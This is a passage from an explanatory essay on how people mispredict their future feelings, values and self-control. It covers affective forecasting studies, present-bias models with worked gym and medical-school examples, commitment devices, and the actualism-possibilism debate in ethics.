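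Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their lives afterwards, but they disagree about how well people predict the strength of a feeling at its peak. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, compared these kinds of prediction in 643 students awaiting an exam grade and 706 Americans around the 2016 election. People predicted the intensity of their emotions better than how often they would feel them or how their mood would be affected, and the error about mood grew with time. So Ruth may be right about how proud she will feel whenever she remembers that she is a doctor, but she is more likely to be wrong about how often she will remember it.

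### Forecasts after marriage, bereavement and job loss

Exam grades and elections make little difference to most people's daily lives. The best evidence on larger changes comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same people every year. Between 1991 and 2004, participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and predicted what it would be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compares the predictions people made at their first interview after a major event with their satisfaction five years later. Neither question mentioned the event, so the confusion that worried Levine and colleagues is much less likely here.

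Odermatt and Stutzer compared each person's satisfaction and forecasts with that person's own satisfaction and forecasts more than three years before the event. This kept long-standing pessimism from being counted as an error caused by the event. The table gives the average differences from these earlier levels, in points on the scale. The last column is the forecast minus the actual result, so a negative number means people were too pessimistic.

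| Event | People at first interview | Satisfaction soon after | Forecast for five years later | Actual five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | 564 | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | 3,226 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Disability | 1,000 | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | 1,768 | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | 672 | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
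| Divorce | 539 | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

Rounding explains the small mismatches.

Widowed people expected to recover about half of the satisfaction they had lost, but on average they recovered all of it. By their second year they were already doing better than they had expected to do in their fifth. Odermatt and Stutzer describe such errors with a version of the projection-bias formula:

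forecast = (1 − α) × future satisfaction + α × present satisfaction

An α of 0 means the forecast is perfect, and an α of 1 means people expect to feel in five years just as they do now. α is 0.50 for widowhood (0.63 divided by the actual recovery of 1.26), 0.33 for unemployment, 0.56 for disability and 0.48 for marriage.

Widowed people might have been too pessimistic because they didn't expect to find a new partner, rather than because they underestimated adaptation, so Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at those who stayed widowed for at least five years. The error of these people was almost the same, at −0.63, and the error of people who remained disabled was −0.32. People who stayed unemployed didn't adapt and, if anything, had been too hopeful. The error was more than twice as large, at −0.49, among 358 people who had become unemployed because their workplace closed, which suggests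 that it doesn't arise just because gloomy people are more likely to lose their jobs.

The result for marriage is much weaker. It was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and the estimate shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer included only people who had given both a forecast and a later rating. The errors for separation and divorce could easily be due to chance.

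The main limitation in applying this study to Ruth is that people made their forecasts after the event. A widow in the survey already knew what losing her husband felt like, but she misjudged how the feeling would change. The study can't show how well people would have predicted their reactions beforehand, when they also had to imagine the event, as Ruth would if asked in her first term how she would feel in her fifth year. People may learn from experience, since exploratory results suggest smaller errors among those who were marrying or losing a job for the second time.

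Lavner, Karney and Bradbury (2013), in *Newlyweds' Optimistic Forecasts of Their Marriage*, studied a commitment more directly. They recruited 251 couples in Florida, all in first marriages less than six months old, and asked both spouses how their feelings about the marriage would change over the next four years. Only five of the 502 spouses expected their feelings to get worse. The most common answer was "much better", which 43 per cent of husbands and 48 per cent of wives chose. The researchers measured satisfaction every six months for four years, and on average it fell.

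Wives who had predicted "much better" lost satisfaction about one and a half times as fast as other wives. The association was small, with a correlation of 0.13, and it didn't appear among husbands. These wives had started out with more stress and lower self-esteem, and reported more physical aggression towards their husbands. When Lavner and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the association fell just short of statistical significance. The wives' predictions may therefore have partly reflected how much there was to improve. Of the wives who had predicted "much better", 12 per cent divorced, compared with 17 per cent of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. After four years of decline, 40 per cent of them again predicted that the next four years would be much better, compared with 17 per cent of the other wives.

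Most of the couples were white and well educated, and many were students. The question was also about change, so the answers don't show how satisfied people expected to be. For example, a wife who chose "stable" may have meant that she was already very happy.

General optimism doesn't seem to harm marriages. In Lavner and colleagues' study, generally optimistic wives were more satisfied with their marriages. Scientific American describes a study of 61 newlywed couples in which marital well-being fell less among people who were optimistic in general, whereas optimism about the relationship itself was linked to lower satisfaction.

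According to Florida State University's *Wedded bliss or miss?*, the psychologist James McNulty and colleagues followed 135 newlywed couples for four years and found that what spouses said about their marriages was unrelated to how their happiness later changed. Their gut feelings were a better predictor. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the findings about dating students, whose ratings of their relationships predicted which would last. Newlyweds may have more reason than dating students to give a cheerful answer.

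These errors don't necessarily lead to bad choices. If Ruth would get used to everything equally, so that the gain from finishing and the loss from quitting are both half as large as she thinks, her threshold stays at 37.5 per cent. If only the gain is half as large, it rises to about 55 per cent. The errors are therefore dangerous when she compares something she will get used to with something she won't. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* names mental illness and chronic pain as the problems people are most likely to undervalue for this reason. Ruth would probably get used to being called "doctor" within months, but if the training made her depressed, she might not get used to that at all.

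### Whether one will still want it

Someone can predict their feelings correctly and still be wrong about what they will want. Ruth may be right that surgery would thrill her at thirty-six, but by then she might prefer a quiet evening with a child to being thrilled.

Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson argued in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described their personality, values or tastes as they were now and as they had been ten years before, while others predicted what they would be like in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of thirty-year-olds with the memories of forty-year-olds, which cover the same decade of life. The older group consistently remembered more change than the younger group predicted. In another study, one group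 said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. Another group would pay an average of only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years ago perform now.

Quoidbach and colleagues compared predictions with memories, so their result could reflect people exaggerating how much they had changed. To check this, the researchers used a long-running American survey that had measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart. They concluded that memories of change were roughly accurate and that people predicted too little change.

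Another criticism, which is harder to answer, is that even people who make the best possible predictions will seem to expect too little change. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less. She is certain to change, but her best single guess is still her present score. Similarly, the best guess about someone's favourite band in ten years may be their current one, even if there is only a 20 per cent chance that it will still be their favourite. The ticket prices avoid this problem, because a buyer who expected to lose interest should pay less. But the buyers weren't spending real money, and an old favourite may be worth less for other reasons, such as a decline in the singer's voice.

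Later evidence suggests that the effect depends on what people are predicting and where they live. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese people. Americans also tended to view their past more negatively, which suggests that memory contributes to the gap. Some people predict too much change in their life satisfaction. Odermatt and Stutzer cite two studies of the German panel in which young people expected improvements that didn't come, while older people were too pessimistic.

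So people expect to change less than they remember changing, but it is less certain that they underestimate how much they will change. Either way, if Ruth's priorities at twenty-four now seem foreign to her, she should expect that her present ones may change too, even though she can't say how.

### Experiences one cannot imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that some choices present a deeper problem than bias. *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Having a first child is the main example. People are supposed to make this choice by imagining life with and without a child and picking the life they would prefer. Paul argues that they can't know what having their own child is like until they have one. If so, they can't judge how good that life would be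 for them, so they can't choose rationally in this way. Paul proposes that they instead decide based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

The argument applies better to parenthood than to Ruth's choice. She has worked beside doctors for years, so she would find much of a doctor's day familiar, but she can't easily imagine being responsible for the decisions.

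Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. For example, someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can learn that nine out of ten people with similar tastes hate it. People could use testimony and statistics about parents in the same way.

Paul replies that an average may not apply to the person deciding. This is true, but it is the ordinary problem of choosing the right comparison group, and it makes an estimate less certain rather than impossible. Paul also argues that people who let statistics overrule their own view of their future would give up an important part of running their own lives. That may be a good reason to dislike the method, but it doesn't show that it is irrational.

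In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people predict their feelings better by imagining an event or by learning how someone else felt about it. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman from the same university had enjoyed meeting him. Those who saw the other woman's rating made errors about half as large. In another experiment, with 88 students, participants predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. They were also more accurate when they knew only how someone else had felt about such an evaluation. Yet most people believed that information about the event itself would be more useful.

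This supports the reply to Paul, because the better forecasters knew almost nothing about what they were going to experience. But a speed date doesn't change anyone's values, and the women all came from the same student community. The experiments show that another person's report can predict feelings about a brief, familiar kind of event better than imagination can, but not that one parent's report would predict how another person would find parenthood. Reactions to parenthood probably vary much more from person to person.

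An experience can also change the values by which people judge it. Most parents may say they are glad they had children, but they are judging by values that parenthood helped to give them. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in a 2009 paper that a choice isn't always good just because one will be glad of it. A girl who has a baby at fourteen may later love the child and be unable to wish she had waited, even though waiting would have been wiser. Even if Ruth knew exactly what she would want after each choice, she would still have to decide how much those future wants should count now.

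### Choosing for more than one set of wants

Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to do this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Each option gets a score from the values the person had in the past, those they have now, and those they would have after choosing it. The option's overall value is a weighted average of these scores. Suppose Ruth's look like this:

| Whose values | Train as a doctor | Stay a nurse |
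|---|---|---|
| Ruth at twenty-two | 3 | 6 |
| Ruth now | 8 | 4 |
| Ruth at forty, after making that choice | 4 | 7 |

If she gives her past values a weight of 0.1, her present values 0.5 and her future values 0.4, training scores 0.3 + 4 + 1.6 = 5.9 and staying scores 0.6 + 2 + 2.8 = 5.4, so she should train. If she lowers the weight on her present values to 0.3 and raises the one on her future values to 0.6, training scores 5.1 and staying scores 6.0, so she should stay.

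Pettigrew's method gives Ruth a way to choose even though her values will change, and it makes the judgements involved explicit. But she still has to make those judgements, and there is no agreed rule for setting the weights on which the answer depends. The method also assumes that a 7 from a contented nurse means the same as a 7 from an ambitious student. And if future values count for a lot, an option can score well just by turning her into someone who is easily pleased.

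The future scores, at least, can come from other people. Ruth could talk to nurses who started medical school at around thirty, including those who left, because doctors who finished can't tell her what quitting is like. She could ask how they spent last Tuesday and how they felt that day, because a question about how they feel about being doctors will make them think about being doctors, which they may not do on most days. She could also ask what they wanted when they started and whether they still want it.

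## Predicting one's own self-control

Even if Ruth is right about how being a doctor would feel and what she will want by then, she may not do the studying needed to become one. Each evening of study takes effort now, but the benefit comes years later. Economists have a simple model of how people make such choices and how they mispredict them.

### The present-bias model

A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. In the usual version of the model, immediate costs and benefits have a weight of 1, and all later ones have a weight of β (beta), which is less than 1. Later ones are also discounted by a factor δ for each period of delay, but this makes little difference over a few weeks, so δ is 1 here. β̂ ("beta-hat") is what the person believes their β will be on later occasions.

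Suppose that a workout takes Dan 6 units of effort and brings him 8 units of health later, and that his β is 0.6. On Sunday, both the effort and the benefit of Monday's workout are in the future, so the workout is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 1.2 to him. On Monday, the effort counts in full, but the benefit still counts for only 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. Since 4.8 is less than 6, Dan stays at home, even though he has learned nothing new about the workout.

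If Dan is naive, his β̂ is 1. He expects to weigh 8 against 6 on Monday and go, so on Sunday he pays a fee of 1 for a workout he values at 1.2. He then stays at home and wastes the fee. If he is sophisticated, his β̂ equals his β of 0.6, so he expects to stay at home and doesn't pay the fee. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains that sophisticated people still overweight today's costs, but they plan expecting to do the same tomorrow.

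Sophisticated Dan can still get himself to the gym with a commitment device. *Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines this as any arrangement people enter into to make it easier to fulfil their own plans. Suppose Dan promises to pay a friend on the spot if he doesn't go. He needs a penalty above 1.2, because 4.8 + 1.2 = 6. He chooses 1.3, goes to the gym and never has to pay it.

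Most people are probably partly naive, with a β̂ between β and 1. If Dan's β̂ is 0.7, he expects to value the benefit at 5.6 on Monday, so he knows he would stay at home without a penalty. He accepts a penalty of 0.5, expecting it to be enough because 5.6 + 0.5 is more than 6. But on Monday he values the benefit at only 4.8, and 4.8 + 0.5 is less than 6, so he stays at home and pays the penalty.

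| Dan's β̂ | Penalty he thinks he needs | What he does | What he loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | pays the fee, stays at home | 1 |
| 0.8 | none | pays the fee, stays at home | 1 |
| 0.7 | just over 0.4 | pays the fee, accepts a penalty of 0.5, stays at home | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | just over 1.2 | pays the fee, accepts a penalty of 1.3, goes | nothing beyond the fee |

So Dan loses more when he understands most of his bias than when he understands none of it. For any β̂ between 0.6 and 0.75, he knows he needs a penalty but underestimates how large it must be. He could protect himself by choosing a much larger penalty than seems necessary, though he would then lose more if he fell ill and couldn't go.

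The model leaves out some of the ways people deal with temptation, such as willpower as the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes it, in which Dan goes today because skipping would lead him to expect to skip next time. Calling Monday's choice a lapse also assumes that Dan's preference on Sunday should count for more than his preference on Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether Dan should treat a lapse he predicts as a fixed fact when he decides what to do.

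### Paying for a gym and not going

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied people in Dan's position, using three years of attendance and billing records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay a monthly fee of up to $85 for unlimited visits or $100 for a ten-visit pass.

The 866 people on a monthly contract without a large subsidy from an employer went an average of 4.36 times a month during their first six months. This came to about $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10. Four in five would have saved money by paying for each visit. Over a whole membership, the average monthly member spent $1,423, which was $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

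These members seem to have expected to go more often. DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 gym members or users in a Californian shopping mall. On average, the interviewees expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, but the club members in the main study went about 4.2 times. The forecasts and the visits came from different people, so the gap is only a rough measure of the error. When the interviewers told people to suppose they would go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass, which suggests that most people don't simply dislike paying by the visit.

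A sophisticated person might also choose the monthly fee. Having to pay at the door would give Dan another reason to skip the workout, so he might prepay to make going easier. But this wouldn't explain why members were so slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. Monthly members also paid extra for the right to leave at any time. Yet after adjusting for age and other differences, about 47 per cent of them were still enrolled after 14 months, compared with 40 per cent of those who had signed up for a year. The annual contract ended automatically, whereas monthly members had to write a letter or go in person to cancel.

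Naivety can lead someone to put off a small chore like this for a long time. Suppose cancelling takes $10 worth of effort and each day of delay wastes $2.33, a thirtieth of a $70 fee. With a β of 0.6, cancelling today feels like a cost of $10. Cancelling tomorrow feels like a cost of 0.6 × ($10 + $2.33), or about $7.40, so Dan puts it off. He expects to cancel tomorrow, but he will face the same choice then.

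DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that people might instead overestimate their future efficiency, for example by expecting to be less busy. That would produce nearly the same pattern of attendance and late cancellation. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings, but not the high attendance forecasts in the mall survey. To tell whether people misjudge their self-control or how busy they will be, researchers need to know what people would choose to do immediately, what they would choose to do later, and what they expect to choose.

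### How much of the bias people foresee

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured all three. Over seven weeks, 100 people chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted what they would choose when a later date arrived. People chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they had to do them immediately, which implies a β of about 0.83.

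The share of the bias that a person understands is

(1 − β̂) / (1 − β)

which is 0 for a naive person and 1 for a sophisticated one. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that their participants understood no more than 24 per cent. For comparison, Dan with a β̂ of 0.7 understands 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. If he understood only 24 per cent, his β̂ would be about 0.90. He would expect to value Monday's benefit at 7.2, feel sure of going, and see no need for a penalty. People with as little insight as Augenblick and Rabin found would therefore often act as if they had none.

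The participants also wanted to do 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they chose just after finishing some than when they chose just before. This is the same projection bias that makes hungry shoppers buy too much. Ruth might therefore predict that she will study less if she is asked at the end of a long shift than if she is asked on a morning off.

*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may have more insight into their own self-control. In this newer experiment, people typed strings of characters online for three days, and the analysis covered the choices of 80 of them. On average, they chose about four more tasks, or 14 per cent more, when the work was for a later day, and they predicted a difference of about three. The estimates of present bias (β) were between 0.70 and 0.79, and those of predicted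 present bias (β̂) were between 0.80 and 0.88.

Cerrone and colleagues paid everyone on the third day to separate impatience about money from reluctance to work. They found little present bias about money on average, perhaps because people can spend money at a different time from when they receive it. They criticised Augenblick and Rabin for assuming that people are equally present-biased about money and effort, and showed that in their own data this assumption made people look more self-aware than they were.

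Estimates of how self-aware the 80 people were depend on the calculation. Their average predictions imply that they foresaw about three quarters of the difference in tasks, and the estimates of β and β̂ imply that they understood between 57 and 67 per cent of the bias. But when Cerrone and colleagues estimated each person's insight separately, as Augenblick and Rabin had done, they got about 26 per cent. The sample was too small for the estimates of β̂ to rule out either complete naivety or full sophistication. There is clearer evidence that most people know the direction of their bias, since 59 of the 77 with usable estimates predicted it correctly.

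Cerrone and colleagues also describe the economist Anastassia Fedyk's finding that people foresee others' present bias better than their own. This fits the daffodil experiment, in which students predicted their peers' generosity better than their own. Dan, for example, may know perfectly well that most new gym members stop going.

### Whether experience helps

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan due on the borrower's next payday. Many people who take one out soon take out another. Critics suspect that borrowers don't anticipate this, and Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* According to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*, the sample was 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centres in Indiana.

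On average, payday borrowers thought they had a 70 per cent chance of borrowing again within eight weeks, and 74 per cent of those with no special incentive did so. The quarter with the least recent experience of payday loans underestimated their chance of borrowing again by about 20 percentage points, while the other three quarters were right on average. The 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics whom the researchers surveyed had predicted much more naivety.

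Allcott and colleagues then measured how much borrowers would value a reward of $100 for staying out of debt. Someone who was happy with their future choices would value it at the amount they expected to receive. Borrowers valued it at more than that, which suggests that they wanted help to change their behaviour. So most of them seem to have known that they would borrow again and wished that they wouldn't, but did so anyway. In the researchers' model, banning the loans would make such people worse off, but limiting repeat loans might help them by making them repay sooner.

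The experienced borrowers may have learned from their mistakes, but the study compared different people rather than following newcomers as they gained experience. Payday loans are well suited to such learning because borrowers find out every few weeks whether their last forecast was right. Gym members have no set date on which to notice their missed visits. Ruth will choose whether to go to medical school only once, so she is more like the inexperienced quarter of borrowers, at least until she has tried a year of evening classes.

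### Penalties that were too small

Dan's penalty of 0.5 has a real counterpart. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2020) reports an experiment with a bank in the Philippines, which offered randomly chosen customers a contract to make regular deposits. Those who signed up chose their own penalty for failing to keep up the payments. About a quarter of the customers offered the contract accepted it, and 55 per cent of those who accepted defaulted.

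The offer raised average savings, so the contract helped some people. But most of those who signed up paid for a commitment they didn't keep. John considered several explanations and thought the data best supported the one in Dan's example, that people had chosen penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. Customers who seemed fully aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up, perhaps because they realised the contract was too weak for them.

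A larger penalty doesn't always make people keep a commitment. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* describes someone who bets $500 that they will train for a race, then discovers that even the thought of losing the money won't reliably get them out of bed at six in the morning. To set the right stake, they needed to know how they respond to stakes, and someone who has never trained for a race has little evidence about that.

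### Why buying commitment is a poor sign of self-awareness

In the simple model, only people who expect to lapse would accept a penalty with no reward attached, so many researchers have treated demand for commitment as proof that people know about their present bias. Such demand is common. *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019) found that students with tasks to finish readily set themselves deadlines. In more than thirty studies of commitment contracts, around a third of people accepted penalties.

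Mariana Carrera and colleagues cast doubt on this reading in 2022, in a field experiment with 1,292 members of a fitness centre. They offered people contracts that penalised them for going to the gym too little or too much. Many people accepted a contract to go less, though few gym members can need protection from excessive exercise. Those who accepted one kind of contract were also more likely to accept the other. Some may have wanted to please the researchers, or had only a vague idea of what the contracts were worth. Cerrone and colleagues point out a more damaging result from the same experiment, which is that making people more aware of their bias can reduce their demand for commitment.

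A penalty also hurts people who have a good reason not to go, so some people will accept one only if they misjudge their own self-control. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that Dan will be ill or stuck at work on Monday. Sophisticated Dan still wants his penalty of 1.3, because a 60 per cent chance of gaining 2 outweighs a 40 per cent chance of losing 1.3 (1.2 − 0.52 = +0.68). Eve has a β of only 0.3, so she would need a penalty above 3.6 to make her go. If she is sophisticated, she turns down a penalty of 3.7, because 1.2 − 1.48 = −0.28. If she wrongly believes that her β will be 0.7, she thinks a penalty of 0.5 would be enough, so she signs up for that, stays at home and pays.

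People may also want commitment when they expect to behave well. Toussaert (2018) found that some people prefer to remove a temptation they expect to resist, because resisting it is unpleasant. Someone may keep biscuits out of the house because they are tired of thinking about them, even if they are confident they wouldn't eat any.

Sophisticated people also have less need to seek out commitment if their job or school already supplies it. In his 2018 lecture *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, the economist David Laibson argued that employers and schools rely heavily on deadlines and other ways of forcing people to work, but rarely advertise them. People who join get the commitment without asking for it, and may then credit their own self-control for work that the deadlines made them do. Ruth may be making this mistake about her work on the ward, but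 medical school also has compulsory placements and exams, so she may need less self-control there than she would to write a novel.

### Expecting too many mistakes

Naive people trust their future selves too much, but Anujit Chakraborty and Chad Kendall found people trusting theirs too little in an experiment without temptation. The details are in their working paper, *Noisy Foresight* (Chakraborty and Kendall, 2022). The University of Miami reported the study's publication in 2026 in *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*.

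In one version of the task, each participant had a dollar. They could withdraw any part of it immediately for 1.5 times its value and leave the rest invested. The investment had an equal chance of offering a high return of 2.2 or a low return, which was zero in some rounds. After seeing the return, the participant could accept it or take a guaranteed return of 1 instead. Anyone offered zero should take the 1, and nearly everybody did. The size of the low return therefore shouldn't have affected how much people invested.

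Chakraborty and Kendall gave 249 Americans twenty such problems and excluded those who repeatedly chose the smaller sum at the end, which left 214. About 60 per cent of them invested less when the low return was worse, even though they would never accept it. They learned almost nothing from practice, and after ten rounds of making the right final choice, they still invested as if they might make the wrong one.

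The researchers compared several explanations, and the best fit was a model they call the "noisy self". In this model, people expect their future selves to make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. If one option is better than the other by d, a person thinks they will choose it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−νd))

where ν (nu) measures how far they trust themselves to notice the difference. Someone who expects to choose correctly 75 per cent of the time when d is 1 expects to do so 90 per cent of the time when d is 2. On average, participants acted as if they would choose correctly 75 per cent of the time in this task, and 70 per cent in a version with an extra step.

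Such doubts can change a decision. A person who always chooses correctly can expect an average return of (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6 from the investment, more than the 1.5 they would get by withdrawing the money. If they expect to choose wrongly a quarter of the time, they value the high branch at 0.75 × 2.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.9 and the low branch at 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. The average is about 1.33, so they withdraw the money.

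Chakraborty and Kendall inferred the 75 per cent figure from how much people invested, and didn't ask them what they expected to do. Some participants may not have predicted their own behaviour and may simply have been put off by seeing a zero. Kendall suggests something like this when he says that people think forwards in time and don't work back from what they will do tomorrow. The model fitted even better when it allowed for people giving less weight to outcomes further along in the problem, although all the money arrived at the same time. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews a wider body of work that traces many such biases to imprecision in how the brain represents a problem.

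### Telling a noisy self from a naive one

The simplest test is to compare what people predict they will do with what they do. Naive people, like the gym members, do worse than they predict, while people with a noisy self-model do better than they predict. Researchers should ask for probabilities, because a single best guess can make people look naive when they aren't. Dan might say "nine visits" because that is the most likely number, even though he thinks he will probably make fewer.

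Timing also helps distinguish naivety from a noisy self-model. Naivety concerns present bias (β), so it should affect predictions only when some costs or benefits will be immediate when the choice is made. Chakraborty and Kendall's participants received all their money at the same time, so present bias can't explain their error. If researchers gave the same people a version in which the worse option was an immediate pleasure, naive people would become too confident, while people with a noisy self-model would still expect to make mistakes.

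Naive people and people who expect to make random mistakes should also differ in what they will pay for. Naive Dan pays too much for opportunities he won't use, such as a gym membership, and pays nothing to restrict himself. Someone who expects random mistakes pays too little for such opportunities, and might pay to remove an option even if it doesn't tempt them. That could be another reason people buy commitments they don't need, though nobody has shown that it explains the contracts to go to the gym less.

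Ruth could make both errors. She may be naive about whether she will revise on a wet November evening, and so overestimate p, her chance of finishing. She may also imagine failing in ways she never would, such as walking out after one bad exam, and so underestimate p. Someone who only warns her against overconfidence could make the second error worse, and that error can do more harm than the first. To check for each error separately, she could write down every Sunday for a month how many evenings she expects to study that week and how likely she thinks she is to give up the course, then compare both forecasts with what she does.

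## Predicting one's future conduct or deciding it

Ruth's Sunday forecasts are odd in that she predicts how many evenings she will study as she might predict how many days it will rain, even though she will decide each evening whether to study. If she expects to manage two evenings and thinks she should manage five, why doesn't she just decide on five?

The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) thinks it is easy to confuse the question of whether one will do something with the question of whether to do it. In *Prediction and Decision*, she gives the example of a player who expects to lose a match. The player may have predicted a loss because her opponent is better, or decided to lose, perhaps to save her strength. Anyone can ask whether she will lose, and the evidence is the same kind that would apply to any player. But only she can settle whether to lose, by weighing the reasons for and against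 it. She would still have to make that decision even if she knew for certain what she would decide.

A person who asks "Will I keep this up?" could be trying to predict their conduct or to decide it. Philosophers disagree about how far people may rely on predictions of their own free choices when they decide what to do.

### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith devised the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. In their version, Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time, but if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it, even though he could.

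The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The next best is that he declines and someone less expert writes it. The worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it, so the book gets no review.

Actualists believe that what he ought to do depends on what he would do afterwards. Accepting would lead to the worst outcome, so they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists believe that it depends on what he could do. His best option is to accept and write the review, and he could do both, so they conclude that he ought to accept.

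The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape their duties by being unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives an extreme example in which a murderer will freely kill ten people later unless he kills one now. He could kill nobody, but by the simple actualist rule he ought to kill one person now.

Jackson and Pargetter's own actualism was subtler. They held that Procrastinate ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and then write. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they explained how he could still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it, so he would no longer have a duty to decline. The drawback is that, on this view, he ought to accept and write, yet it is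 false that he ought to accept.

Possibilism has the opposite problem, because following it can lead to the worst outcome. Suppose a woman who is afraid of flying would be best off buying a plane ticket and using it, but would not board the plane if she bought one. Possibilists say she ought to buy the ticket, which would waste her money. They can reply that she also has a conditional duty: given that she won't board, she ought not to buy. Some add that a friend should advise her not to buy even though, strictly speaking, the advice is false. Similarly, if lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what they are told, one shouldn't tell the child to turn right.

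This reply is less helpful to someone advising herself. Ruth can't usefully tell herself something she believes to be false, so in practice she would have to follow the conditional duty, which gives the same answer as actualism.

Possibilism can also excuse people from working on their weaknesses. Another of the encyclopedia's examples is Andy, who will give his spare money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. If he plays video games instead, he will spend the money on more games. Possibilists have to say that playing tonight is permissible, because he could do so and still give the money away tomorrow.

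Douglas Portmore proposed an intermediate view, securitism, which counts a future course of action as an option only if a person can secure it now. They can secure it if they could now have intentions and reasonable attitudes that would lead them to carry it out. Suppose Procrastinate would fail to write the review only because he would accept with no intention of writing it. If he could accept sincerely, and would then write the review, he ought to accept sincerely and write it. But if he would put it off whatever he intended now, he ought to decline.

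Under securitism, people can still escape a duty if their weakness is deep enough, and the verdict on an act can change over time. The philosopher Jacob Ross described a woman named Sally. Other people will corrupt her character through no fault of her own. Nothing she intends now would keep her from killing someone in five years, but she can make sure that she kills one person and not two. When the time comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Under Portmore's rule, killing one person is acceptable now as part of her plan, but it will be wrong when she does it.

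For a decision like Ruth's, securitism still seems the most useful of the three views. The decision rule pB − (1 − p)L is actualist in spirit, because p is the chance that she would finish, even though she could finish whatever p is. Portmore's condition helps her choose which p to use. Suppose her chance of finishing is 0.3 if she only accepts the place, but 0.5 if she also gives up her weekend shifts now and joins a study group. Accepting alone is worth −12, but accepting with these changes is worth 50 − 30 = +20. She should therefore estimate p for the best plan she can put in place today.

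### When a prediction becomes an excuse

Planning around one's own expected failure can be responsible. Hieronymi describes a parent who believes she should let her child cry but knows she won't. She can go out and leave her partner in charge. She still has a problem, because she has to treat her later self as unreliable. But this is ordinary weakness of will, and she has dealt with it sensibly.

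The same kind of prediction can serve as an excuse. The philosopher Stephen White, whom Hieronymi quotes, imagines Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has told Pierre something embarrassing. Pierre reasons that he will reveal it sooner or later, so he may as well tell it now and impress the popular crowd. In another version, Pierre tells the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would harm his friend far more. White condemns Pierre in the first version but thinks he could be justified in the second.

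White's rule is that people shouldn't use their expected wrongdoing or imprudence to gain something they would have to give up if they were better or stronger. Hieronymi would say, slightly differently, that people choosing a next-best plan should still be guided by the reasons they would act on if they could rely on themselves. Both rules exclude the reasoning of White's dieter, who eats the extra-cheese pizza today because he expects to abandon his diet eventually.

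Ruth can pass this test if she declines the place because she would probably quit and lose several years. She would fail it if she took the place and then skipped revision one night because she would probably quit anyway.

### Promises against the odds

Suppose Owen has tried to stop smoking five times and always failed. He now wants to promise his daughter that he will stop. Someone who knew only this record could estimate his chance of stopping this time with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. This gives one success in seven attempts, or about 14 per cent.

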